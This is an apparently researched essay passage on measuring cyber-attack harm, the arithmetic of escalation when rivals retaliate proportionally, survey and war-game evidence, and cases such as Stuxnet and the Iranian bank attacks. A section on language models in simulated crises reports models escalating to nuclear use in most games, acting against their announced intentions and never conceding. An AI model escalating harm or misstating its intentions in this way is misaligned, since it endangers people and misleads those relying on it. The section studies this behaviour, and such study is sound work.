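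User-hours avoid some of these problems. The measure multiplies the number of people who lose a service by the hours they go without it, so 5,000 people locked out for eight hours lose 40,000 user-hours. Telecom regulators have used it for years. The US Federal Communications Commission requires carriers to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect 900,000 user-minutes, or 15,000 user-hours. The measure works even where nobody loses money, but it counts an hour without a game the same as an hour without blood tests. It can also give the same total for 40,000 people cut off for an hour and a small village cut off for a month, and it records no harm from data theft that doesn't interrupt a service.

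### Severity categories and weighted scores

Governments mostly measure incidents to decide who should respond. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* sets out six levels, of which Category 1 is the most severe. Category 1 is a national emergency, in which an attack disrupts essential services for a sustained period or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or to deaths. Category 6 is an attack on one person, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organization. Ministers lead the response to Category 1 incidents, and local police lead the response to Category 6. In the year to August 2025, 204 incidents fell in the top three categories, including 18 in Category 2 and none in Category 1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the agency's annual review.

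These categories mix harm with risk. An attack that does little to a large organization can still reach Category 4 if it "poses a considerable risk". That is sensible for allocating help, but a defender that answered a Category 4 incident with equal harm might be responding to harm that never occurred. The numbering can also mislead, since severity increases toward 1 on the NCSC's scale and toward 5 on the CMC's.

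The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) produces a number from 0 to 100. OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body that includes both the United States and Russia, describes the method. Officials score an incident under eight headings:

- functional impact
- observed activity
- location of the activity
- the kind of attacker
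- information impact
- recoverability
- dependence of other sectors
- potential impact

CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, sets an incident's priority by taking a weighted average of the incident's scores. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an agency that reports an incident gets a rating within an hour. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) aims to issue its rating within 30 days.

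An incident's score depends heavily on the weights given to each kind of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident scores 80 for functional impact and 20 for information impact. An agency that weights function three times as heavily gets 65, while an agency with the opposite weights gets 35. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version of the calculator, recommends that organizations set their own options and values, and its example settings are not the ones the government uses. Two organizations can therefore apply the same system to the same facts and get different scores without either making a mistake.

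Several NCISS categories don't measure harm either. One is the type of attacker, so the same damage can get different scores depending on who caused it. This helps an agency decide which incident to look at first, but it makes the score a poor measure of what the victim lost.

The British, American and CMC scales also count only domestic harm. The NCSC considers the effects on British services and the British economy. The Jaguar Land Rover attack halted production worldwide, but the CMC's £1.9 billion figure covers only the damage in Britain. If country A used a scale like these to rate both the outage at its port and its own reply, the outage would get a score, but wiping a server in country B would score close to nothing because the broadcaster and the 400 firms are abroad. Using the same scale for both sides' losses does not help if the scale leaves out one side's.

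Academic researchers have concentrated on listing harms before scoring them. *A taxonomy of cyber-harms* (Agrafiotis, Nurse, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2018) sorts the effects of attacks into five groups: physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational, and social. It also examines how one harm leads to others. Sadie Creese, a co-author, later joined the CMC's committee, which scores roughly one of the five groups. Such a list is useful for checking what a measure omits, but it doesn't weight the harms, so a defender can't use it to decide whether a patient's fear matters more than damage to a bank's reputation.

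### The factors for judging a use of force

Lawyers ask whether a cyber operation is severe enough to count as force. States that have addressed the question judge by consequences, and many use a test of "scale and effects" that the ICJ first applied to armed attacks. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) traces how the Tallinn experts borrowed the test. Under rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. This comparison is much more useful when an operation crashes an aircraft than when it takes a server offline.

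For such cases the experts listed thirteen factors that states would probably consider. Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, had proposed the core of the list in the late 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), written for the US Congress, explains seven of them:

- Severity: physical harm to people or property is enough by itself, and minor inconvenience is not.
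- Immediacy: fast effects leave less time to settle the dispute peacefully.
- Directness: a long chain between the act and the damage weakens the case.
- Invasiveness: breaking into a well-secured system is more serious.
- Measurability: damage that a state can identify and quantify weighs more.
- Presumptive legitimacy: international law does not generally forbid propaganda or espionage, so such operations start with a presumption in their favor.
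- Responsibility: the more closely a state is involved, the more likely others are to see force.

The other six are military character, the political climate, the implications for future military force, the attacker's identity, its record, and the nature of the target.

Severity is the only factor that can decide by itself whether a cyber operation counts as force. Schmitt and Pakkam suggest that a highly invasive operation that causes only inconvenience would probably not count, while one that cripples an economy might. No state has rejected the approach of weighing several factors, but each picks its own, and Schmitt and Pakkam conclude that there is "no consensus recipe". Denmark names eight factors. France looks at the origin of the operation, whether the instigator is military, how far the intrusion went, its effects and the target. The African Union adds duration and the type of weapon.

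The responsibility factor works against the port's defender. The intrusion may be the work of criminals with no link to a government, but A's reply comes from a state-run port's software, which is plainly acting for a state. Measurability favors the side with better records. The port can document its losses to the dollar, whereas a shopkeeper in B whose website vanished may have no record of the sales she missed.

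### What governments count as harm

Governments agree about the worst cases. In 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that cyber activities causing "death, injury, or significant destruction" would likely count as force, and gave a nuclear meltdown, an opened dam and crashed planes as examples. Iran's armed forces pointed to widespread and grave material damage to property or people in a 2020 declaration. In 2015 a UN expert group that included China and Russia agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. A port would normally count as critical infrastructure, so A and B might at least agree that halting a port's operations is wrong.

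States disagree more about economic damage without physical effects. France accepts that a cyber operation without physical damage can be a use of force, and that one aimed at the economy may in some circumstances be an armed attack. Norway says that sabotaging a state's banking system may amount to a use of force, and Denmark and the Netherlands do not rule it out. US statements focus on physical consequences, but the United States treats every use of force as an armed attack that may justify self-defense. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, no other state has publicly taken that view of cyber operations. France recognizes more kinds of harm than the United States does but reserves the right of self-defense for the gravest.

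Governments clearly mind losing data but have mostly declined to call its theft unlawful in itself. The Congressional Research Service describes espionage as presumptively legitimate, however invasive, provided nobody physically enters the other country. The United States has made one exception, promising not to use cyber surveillance to steal foreign companies' information for the benefit of American firms. This treats commercial theft as a harm but leaves ordinary spying alone. In ITPro's *Counting the consequences of cyber attacks*, Schmitt asked what should follow if a state merely stays in another's system with malware it has not activated, or collects "mountains of data on people". He offered no answer, and states had not agreed on one.

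The United States and Iran define unlawful election interference differently. American legal advisers have said since 2016 that a state violates the rule against intervention if it stops another country from holding an election or manipulates the results. Iran's declaration also covers mass messages meant to sway foreign voters. American practice is less clear-cut than the legal statements. In 2018, US prosecutors indicted Russians for a covert social media campaign around the 2016 election, so the United States evidently counts foreign persuasion as a harm when the people behind it hide their identity.

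China and Russia go furthest in treating information itself as a danger. In 2011 they and two Central Asian states sent the UN a draft code of conduct that would have committed its signatories to cooperate in curbing information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. Russia's 2016 information security doctrine lists foreign pressure on traditional moral values, especially among the young, as a threat. China holds that each government may regulate the internet on its own territory and that other states must not use networks to interfere in its internal affairs. The United States and its allies have long seen such proposals as cover for censorship.

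Suppose B takes the Chinese or Russian view of harm and A the American one. B might regard A's foreign-language news service as a hostile operation that has been running for years. A would score the harm from that service as zero, so it would see the port intrusion as the first attack. If the broadcaster on the shared server is B's own, silencing it harms what B's government guards most closely. B's government might privately welcome the wipe if the broadcaster is a dissident station, but still protest in public.

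### Four ways to lack a shared scale

The disagreements so far are of different kinds, and they call for different remedies. It helps to write each side's total for an event as a weighted sum, H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the score on one measure (dollars, hours) and each w is the importance that side gives to it. A and B can fail to share a scale in four ways:

- Different units. A reports the damage in dollars and B reports it in hours without service. An exchange rate that both accept would solve this.
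- Different weights. Both count dollars and hours, but B thinks an hour without its broadcaster matters ten times as much as an hour without a port. More evidence will not settle that, though bargaining might.
- Rankings without amounts. B can say that the wipe was worse than the outage but not how much worse. The NCSC's categories are of this kind, since nothing makes the step from 4 to 3 equal to the step from 3 to 2. Adding or dividing such numbers gives a result with no meaning.
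- Unrecognized harms. B counts information that threatens its rule, and A gives it a weight of zero. No change of units can turn zero into something.

Economists faced the same difficulty in comparing people's satisfaction. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction exceeds another's, so such comparisons were value judgments and not science. John Harsanyi replied in a 1955 paper on welfare and ethics that people make these comparisons every day by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He thought human psychology was similar enough for this to produce real, if fallible, knowledge.

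Harsanyi also proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, if each person's preferences, and society's, meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. This has the same form as the sum above, but the theorem does not supply the weights. A utility scale has no natural unit, so one can multiply a person's utility by ten, divide that person's weight by ten, and get the same W. Disputes about units are therefore hard to separate from disputes about weights, and agreeing on the formula does little to settle the quarrel between A and B.

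Harsanyi's method of imagining oneself with another's tastes also fits states badly. Officials in A can imagine the annoyance of a viewer in B whose channel is off the air. It is harder to say what it would mean to share the tastes of a government, which is not one mind and may value its own survival above its citizens' convenience. Harsanyi's sum would include the harm to viewers, while international law considers the injury to the state, so the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

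In work published in 1970, Amartya Sen proposed comparing total welfare using a range of weights for different people's gains and losses, and accepting only the conclusions that hold across the whole range. His example was Nero fiddling while Rome burned. Someone who refuses all comparisons between people cannot even say that total welfare fell, because Nero enjoyed himself. But someone who counts Nero's pleasure several times as much as anyone else's can still say it fell, because the other Romans lost so much. Sen's method leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, which he thought better than claiming a precision nobody has. It also depends on agreement about what belongs in the sum and how wide the range should be.

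### The port case in invented numbers

The scores below are invented for the port case. The third measure ranks how deeply an event intrudes on a state's functions, from 0 to 5. A score of 1 means someone entered a system without stopping anything, 2 means one state-run service stopped for some hours, and 4 means a broadcaster went off the air.

| Measure | Outage at the port in A | Entering the server in B | Wiping the server in B |
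|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | $2 million | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| User-hours lost | 40,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Intrusion on state functions (0 to 5) | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Wiping the server does 15% as much damage as the outage when measured in money, and half as much when measured in user-hours. An engineer in A who tracks those two measures would call the wipe restrained. The wipe ranks two steps above the outage on the third measure, so an official in B who cares mainly about that one would call it excessive, though both have their facts right.

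Combining the measures into one score does not settle whether the wipe or the outage was worse, because the answer depends on the weights. If the outage counts as 1 on every measure, the wipe counts as 0.15, 0.5 and, for intrusion on state functions, 2. With equal weights, the wipe averages 0.88 and looks slightly milder than the outage. If intrusion gets half the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally, the wipe averages 1.16 and looks worse. The wipe scores worse than the outage once the weight on intrusion passes about 40%.

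Even that calculation treats a ranking as an amount, although the ranking doesn't show that 4 is twice as bad as 2. B's officials could relabel the 4 as 40, or A's engineers could relabel it as 2.1, without changing the order of the three events. With equal weights, the first change makes the wipe almost seven times as bad as the outage, and the second makes it 57% as bad. An automated defender that averaged such numbers would produce a precise answer determined mostly by whoever chose the labels.

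The comparison in the money row also depends on whether losses are adjusted for income. If average income in B were a tenth of A's, a loss of $300,000 there would take the same share of people's income as $3 million in A, which is more than the port lost. The user-hours depend on whom B counts. The figure of 20,000 might include only people who log in to the hosted sites, and adding the broadcaster's audience could raise the wipe's user-hours above the outage's.

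Entering the server scores below the outage on all three measures, so it counts as milder whatever the weights and however anyone relabels the ranking. Sen's method allows this kind of conclusion without an exchange rate between dollars and hours, but B has to accept the list of measures. If B follows the African Union's view that any unauthorized access by a state is unlawful, it might add a fourth measure for wrongs committed by a foreign government. If the intruders turned out to be criminals acting on their own, B would then score the outage at 0 on that measure and A's entry at 1.

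## When equal responses escalate, and what research on escalation finds

A and B can agree on every fact about the port and the server and still disagree about which event was worse. If each side then responds in strict proportion to the harm it counts, the damage can grow with every round, even though both intend only to get even. Escalation is a rise in the severity or kind of hostile acts from one exchange to the next, and a short model shows when equal responses lead to it.

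### The arithmetic of getting even

The model uses two numbers for each side. The response factor, k, is the harm a defender aims to return divided by the harm it believes it suffered, both on its own scale. A defender with k = 1 aims to return as much harm as it believes it suffered. The other number, m, is the harm from an action as the receiver counts it, divided by the harm from the same action as the sender counts it. If B thinks it did $1 million of damage to A, and A puts the damage at $1.5 million, A's m is 1.5.

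Write k₁ and m₁ for A, k₂ and m₂ for B, and start with a harm that A counts as h.

1. A sends back what it considers k₁ × h.
2. B counts that blow as m₂ × k₁ × h.
3. B sends back what it considers k₂ × m₂ × k₁ × h.
4. A counts that blow as m₁ × k₂ × m₂ × k₁ × h.

A full exchange, one reply from each side, multiplies the harm by G = k₁ × k₂ × m₁ × m₂, and n exchanges multiply it by Gⁿ.

| k for A and B | m for A and B | Growth per exchange | Harm after five exchanges |
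|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 times the start |
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 times the start |
| 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.5 and 1.5 | About 1 | Level |
| 0.44 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | About 1 | Level |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.56 | 6% of the start |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 1 | Level |

If both sides try only to repay the harm they feel, but each counts that harm at 1.5 times the sender's figure, the port's $2 million loss grows to about $115 million by A's count after five exchanges. The damage stays level if both sides cut their replies to two thirds of the harm they feel. A can also hold it level alone, because the growth depends on the product of the fractions the two sides return. But A then has to return less than half of what it feels while B keeps repaying in full.

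Different units do no harm by themselves. If A's m is 2 and B's is 0.5, A is in effect counting in half-dollars and B in dollars. A's figures double every loss, including the ones it inflicts, so the two factors cancel. Rearranging the product of the two m's shows why this always happens:

m₁ × m₂ = (A's loss ÷ B's loss, as A counts them) ÷ (A's loss ÷ B's loss, as B counts them)

Each side's unit cancels out of its own ratio. With k = 1 on both sides, harm grows only when A rates its own loss, relative to B's, more highly than B does. This means each side gives its own losses more relative weight than the other side gives them.

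Equal responses can escalate even when neither side is dishonest or vain. In the invented scores for the port, the outage cost $2 million or 40,000 user-hours, and the wipe cost $300,000 or 20,000 user-hours. Suppose A counts only money, B counts only user-hours, and both apply their measure fairly to everyone. A responds to a $2 million outage with $2 million of damage, which takes nearly seven wipes. B counts those as about 133,000 user-hours and responds with 3.3 outages, so the harm has more than tripled in one exchange. If A counts user-hours and B counts money, the harm shrinks. A responds with two wipes, B counts $600,000 of damage, and B's response is less than a third of an outage. Escalation depends on whether each side's measure gives more weight to the kind of attack that side suffers. Governments probably choose measures that do, because they focus on what has just gone wrong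 at home.

The model is crude because it treats harm as one number, keeps k and m fixed, and assumes that both sides always reply, never run out of targets, and never decide that the conflict isn't worth continuing. It best describes two parties that, like software, follow the rule "return exactly as much harm as you received" to the letter.

### Two eyes for an eye

*Two Eyes for an Eye*, a 2003 paper by Shergill, Bays and colleagues, gives the cleanest measurement of m. Six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor began each trial with a push of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a few coins. The researchers told each person to return the force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, and it rose significantly in every pair. The instructions set k to 1, so m was about 1.38.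 A full exchange of two turns therefore nearly doubled the force, and five exchanges would multiply it by 25.

A second experiment looked for the cause. Twelve people each felt a push from the motor and tried to reproduce it. They consistently pressed too hard with their own finger but were much more accurate with a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues propose that the brain predicts the results of its own movements and weakens the sensation, so a force people make themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

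States don't feel force through fingertips, and the joystick result hints that a machine in between can remove this bias. The analogy holds better for information. An attacker knows what damage it intended but may never see the rest, while the victim pays for the whole clean-up without knowing what the attacker intended. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which a nuclear-armed state mistakes espionage for an attack on its deterrent. The spying state would count the harm as close to zero, and its victim might count it as the start of a nuclear war. Nobody has estimated m for cases like these, so 1.5 is only an illustration.

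### Mistakes and mistaken blame

So far, every strike in the model has been deliberate and has hit the right party. Game theorists have studied the effects of mistakes, mostly with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, works well when nobody makes a mistake. But a single accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off alternating retaliation that continues until another accident interrupts it.

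*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three ways to handle mistaken moves. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished. A contrite player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. A Pavlov player switches moves whenever it scored badly in the last round. In tournaments and simulations, generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, while contrition restored cooperation faster among players that had.

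Generosity corresponds to a k below 1. Contrition is harder to build into a defender, because it has to detect that its own reply was the mistake. If the port's software wipes an innocent company's server, it may miss the error and would then treat B's reply as a fresh attack. The game also makes every defection the same size, so it explains retaliation that never stops better than retaliation that grows.

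Retaliating against a cyber attack adds the risk of hitting the wrong party. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only a noisy signal of what happened. She can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack, or blame the wrong attacker. In the model, her loss from striking an innocent party is 1, so she does best to strike a suspect whenever the benefit of punishing the guilty party is larger than the probability that this suspect is innocent. If the benefit is 0.3, she should be more than 70% sure that the suspect is guilty before striking.

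Under this rule, one aggressive attacker makes all the others more willing to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X and Y attack equally often and that a certain trail of evidence implies a 60% chance that Y was responsible. If X doubles its rate of attack, that chance falls to 43%. A defender who acts on better than even odds will then retaliate against X, even though Y may well be responsible, so Y has less reason to hold back. Baliga and colleagues see this logic in false-flag operations, such as Russia's use of North Korean IP addresses during the 2018 Winter Olympics, as reported by American officials.

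Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate harder after some attacks, but may do best to retaliate less when attribution is especially ambiguous. Baliga and colleagues gave policymakers the same advice in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019).

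Their game ends once the defender has struck, so the wrongly accused party never gets a turn and a mistake carries a fixed penalty. When each side repays harm, a mistake starts a second conflict with someone who regards the strike as unprovoked. This nearly happened in 1998, when the US Defense Department traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

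### What people choose in surveys and war games

Most research on cyber escalation examines how strongly people retaliate the first time. It gives some evidence about k, a little about m, and almost none about what happens by the fifth exchange.

In a 2019 study, which they also described for the political science site Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans respond to the harm or to the weapon that caused it. Almost 1,100 people read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. Schneider's slides (NSI, 2018) list nine scenarios, all involving a power plant, that varied the weapon and the consequences. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes if it was a cyber attack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear.

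The same number of deaths drew a milder response when a cyber attack caused them. This is a problem for any defender that scores harm only by its effects, since the people on the receiving end may also weigh the means. It also suggests that people treat cyber harm as less serious than equal harm by other means, which would slow escalation. The reason is uncertain. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people cannot picture a lethal cyber attack, or that such attacks are less visible and harder to attribute, but *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks, points out that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses.

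The discount may also shrink as attacks get worse. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favor retaliation in kind but want harsher replies as damage and deaths increase. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in three countries that found strong support for retaliation only after lethal cyber attacks.

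Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used 2,993 survey responses from the United States, Russia and Israel in *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019). Respondents advised Green, an invented nuclear power in a crisis over a territorial dispute with its rival Purple. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed in whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green had cyber options for its response.

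| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Cyber options made almost no difference to the overall rate of escalation. Of the 1,495 people who had them, 156 chose to escalate, compared with 155 of the 1,498 who did not. But they did change which proportional response some people chose. Among Americans who responded proportionally, 110 of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 66 of those with them. Jensen and Valeriano take this as a sign that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond without sending troops. Escalation was also a minority choice in an earlier survey of 800 people online. About 52% chose to de-escalate and 18% wanted escalatory offensive operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly,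 the United States is under attack* (2018).

But the researchers decided which replies counted as proportional. Their list ranged from a private diplomatic warning to a show of force, and Purple might have seen those two very differently. Each respondent also made only one choice, and Purple never replied to it.

War games come closer to real decisions because teams argue for hours and some players have held the relevant jobs. According to the Atlantic Council study, Schneider reviewed games from 2011 to 2016 and found that officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. Discussing similar evidence, Kreps and Schneider say that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyber attack of any size than to answer it with military force.

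*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest such game, in which 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state facing an equally matched rival. Some teams learned that they could disable the rival's nuclear command system, some that the rival could disable theirs, some both, and some neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, but 9% did in the harsher one, where the rival had invaded.

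Feeling vulnerable mostly made teams cautious, while having the cyber weapon made them less so. In the harsher scenario, 82% of the teams that had the weapon but not the vulnerability used it, and 21% of them also used nuclear weapons. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. The handouts described the weapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical, equally uncertain language, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. A little over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. People who overrate their own tools will also misjudge what those tools do to others, which is one plausible reason for m to differ from 1.

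Some teams that were vulnerable to cyberattack tried to protect their deterrent by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One planned to tell the enemy that it had done so. Schneider and colleagues regard this as one of the game's most worrying results, because automation and delegation raise the chance of an accidental launch.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments in which language models play both sides of a crisis can run for as many turns as a researcher wants, so they can follow a dispute through repeated replies, which the surveys cannot. However, nearly all of them cast the model as a head of state with an army, a role very different from that of a program guarding a network port.

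Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which a language model played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some runs began with a cyber attack. All five models tested escalated at first, sometimes abruptly and unpredictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025.

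Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think concern about escalation by language models is overstated. They reran the game from a neutral starting situation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to behave badly. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attack. The average was 6.37 with the default settings and 3.33 with a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Telling the model to write private notes on de-escalation before acting reduced the average to 2.76, 57% below the default, and ended nuclear use. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8%.

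That is good evidence that simple controls help, but weaker evidence that they are enough, because scores still rose over the two weeks, reaching about 6.5 on the last day compared with 11.1 without the controls. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, ten runs at a time. Their result also shows how much the outcome depends on a setting that a hurried operator could leave unchanged.

Newer models are more capable and in some respects more troubling. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then acted without seeing the other's move. They were free to act differently from what they had announced. Payne scored the actions on a scale from negative values for concessions to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude crossed the threshold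 for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Across 329 turns, the models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Contrition of the kind Wu and Axelrod recommend requires a player to accept a loss without retaliating, so this suggests that a model may not adopt it unprompted.

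Payne's simulation also included accidents, which had a small probability of replacing a player's chosen action with a harsher one. Only that player knew about the replacement. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a severe step short of all-out war, and an accident turned it into all-out war. After an accident, the two sides' accounts of the action differ even if neither side is biased.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further under deadlines, with a typical peak of 900 in crises with a time limit and 175 in open-ended ones. Payne cautions that the time limits were tied to particular scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The games also had winners, which rewards escalation. An automated defender that has seconds to contain an intruder always works under a deadline, but nobody has tested whether the same pattern appears there.

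A language model may also have no stable k. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed the decision. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models as players in repeated conflict games, warns that their behavior reflects training data, system instructions and prompts, and that such experiments cannot replace history or studies of people.

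### Whether the record holds for automated defenders

Schneider, quoted by Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*, has described an "emerging consensus among researchers" that cyber attacks are not unusually escalatory. Valeriano and Jensen reached a similar view from the record of exchanges between rival states, arguing in a Cato Institute paper that covert cyber operations mostly serve to manage escalation. They recommended a defensive posture with limited operations to restrain rivals, and did not conclude that retaliating is safe.

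Erica Lonergan has written for the Atlantic Council that experts long assumed cyber operations tend to escalate, and that war games, surveys and statistical work have only recently begun to change their minds. She and Shawn Lonergan have argued that the tools limit escalation. A state needs access to the right network at the right moment, and gaining access can take months. The effects are uncertain and usually modest, so a leader who wants to hit back harder may have nothing suitable ready. Using a capability can also make it useless for later attacks, because the victim may find and fix the vulnerability.

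Critics argue that the evidence doesn't cover the cases that matter most. The Institute for Defense Analyses challenged the claim that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that no two nuclear-armed equals have ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and that academic research gives no basis for confidence about what would happen if they did. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) similarly questions applying existing findings to a clash between the United States and China. These arguments justify doubt, but they don't show that escalation is likely.

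Jason Healey and Robert Jervis offer a way to reconcile the two camps in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They argue that cyber operations release pressure in calm periods but can push states toward war in acute crises. They define stability as negative feedback, in which a push in one direction calls up forces that push back. In the model, negative feedback is a G below 1 and positive feedback is a G above 1. On their account, the same two countries could move from one to the other without changing their weapons, which would explain why a long period of calm is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

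That record may also be a poor guide to automated defense, because much of the restraint in it came from people. Officials ignored attacks, waited for better evidence, or had no capability ready. Elbaum and Panter favor using language models in national security, but they concede that acting very fast may be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders sometimes need to slow things down until tempers cool.

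In this model, ignoring some attacks makes long escalation much less likely. With k = 1 and m = 1.5 on both sides, five exchanges produced growth of 58 times. If each side instead had a 50% chance of answering each attack, and the conflict ended when one went unanswered, the chance of completing five exchanges would be 1 in 1,024, because that takes ten replies in a row. Two automated defenders instructed to answer every attack would always complete all five, and would take five minutes if each reply took 30 seconds.

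The restraint that comes from the tools may weaken as well. If software can find flaws and gain access in minutes, a side that wants to retaliate is less likely to lack the means, and the Lonergans' argument loses some of its force. Their point about uncertain effects still holds, but uncertainty can also lead to escalation, since a reply that does more damage than its sender intended raises m.

However, automated defenders already respond to enormous numbers of attacks every day without escalation. This is because they mostly block traffic and isolate machines, which does almost no harm even by the attacker's own measure, so the attacker has little reason to retaliate. Software could also hold to a k of 0.5 when an angry minister would not. But there is no recorded case of two automated defenders entering each other's systems in response to each other. Neither the lack of escalation so far,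 which reflects human restraint and the use of blocking, nor the worrying simulations, which tested language models playing presidents, directly shows whether such an exchange would escalate.

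## What past exchanges between states show

Few exchanges between states are publicly known to have reached a second attack, and someone usually disputes that it was a response to the first. The evidence varies in quality. Sometimes a government has officially named the attacker, but often the source is a newspaper quoting anonymous officials, and outsiders have inferred some links only from the order of events.

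### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and the American banks

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a self-copying program, in 2010. It looked for the Siemens controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, changed the speed of the rotors to damage them, and showed the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with only a limited number. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the program, but neither country has officially acknowledged doing so.

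Many accounts treat two attacks in 2012 as Iran's revenge. In August a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and left a picture of a burning American flag. In September, floods of junk traffic began knocking the websites of large American banks offline.

The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for the attacks on the banks. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians whose employers worked for the Iranian government. The prosecutors counted 46 victims, attacks on at least 176 days and tens of millions of dollars in costs. In a leaked briefing from April 2013, NSA analysts wrote that intercepted communications indicated retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. Most of these cases lack such evidence about motive. But "Western action" could include sanctions as well as Stuxnet, and the people who claimed responsibility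 for the attacks blamed an American video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad.

The idea that the Aramco attack was retaliation for Stuxnet comes from outsiders. The group that claimed the attack cited Saudi policy in countries such as Syria and Bahrain. The same NSA briefing attributed the attack to Iran and mentioned a closer precedent, a destructive attack on Iran's oil industry in April 2012. Saudi Arabia had no known part in that attack or in Stuxnet, so any retaliation hit a country friendly to the suspected attackers.

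The harm is as hard to compare. Aramco said oil production continued throughout, while Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, called the attack probably the most destructive the private sector had seen. Unlike Stuxnet, the bank attacks did no physical damage, but they inconvenienced far more people.

The United States is not known to have answered the bank attacks in kind. According to The Washington Post, officials considered striking a network in Iran, judged it too provocative, and instead asked more than 100 countries to help cut off the attack traffic. The attacks faded in mid-2013, a few months before Iran signed an interim nuclear deal with six powers. The nuclear talks may have helped end the attacks, but this has not been shown.

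### Sony and the promise of a proportional reply

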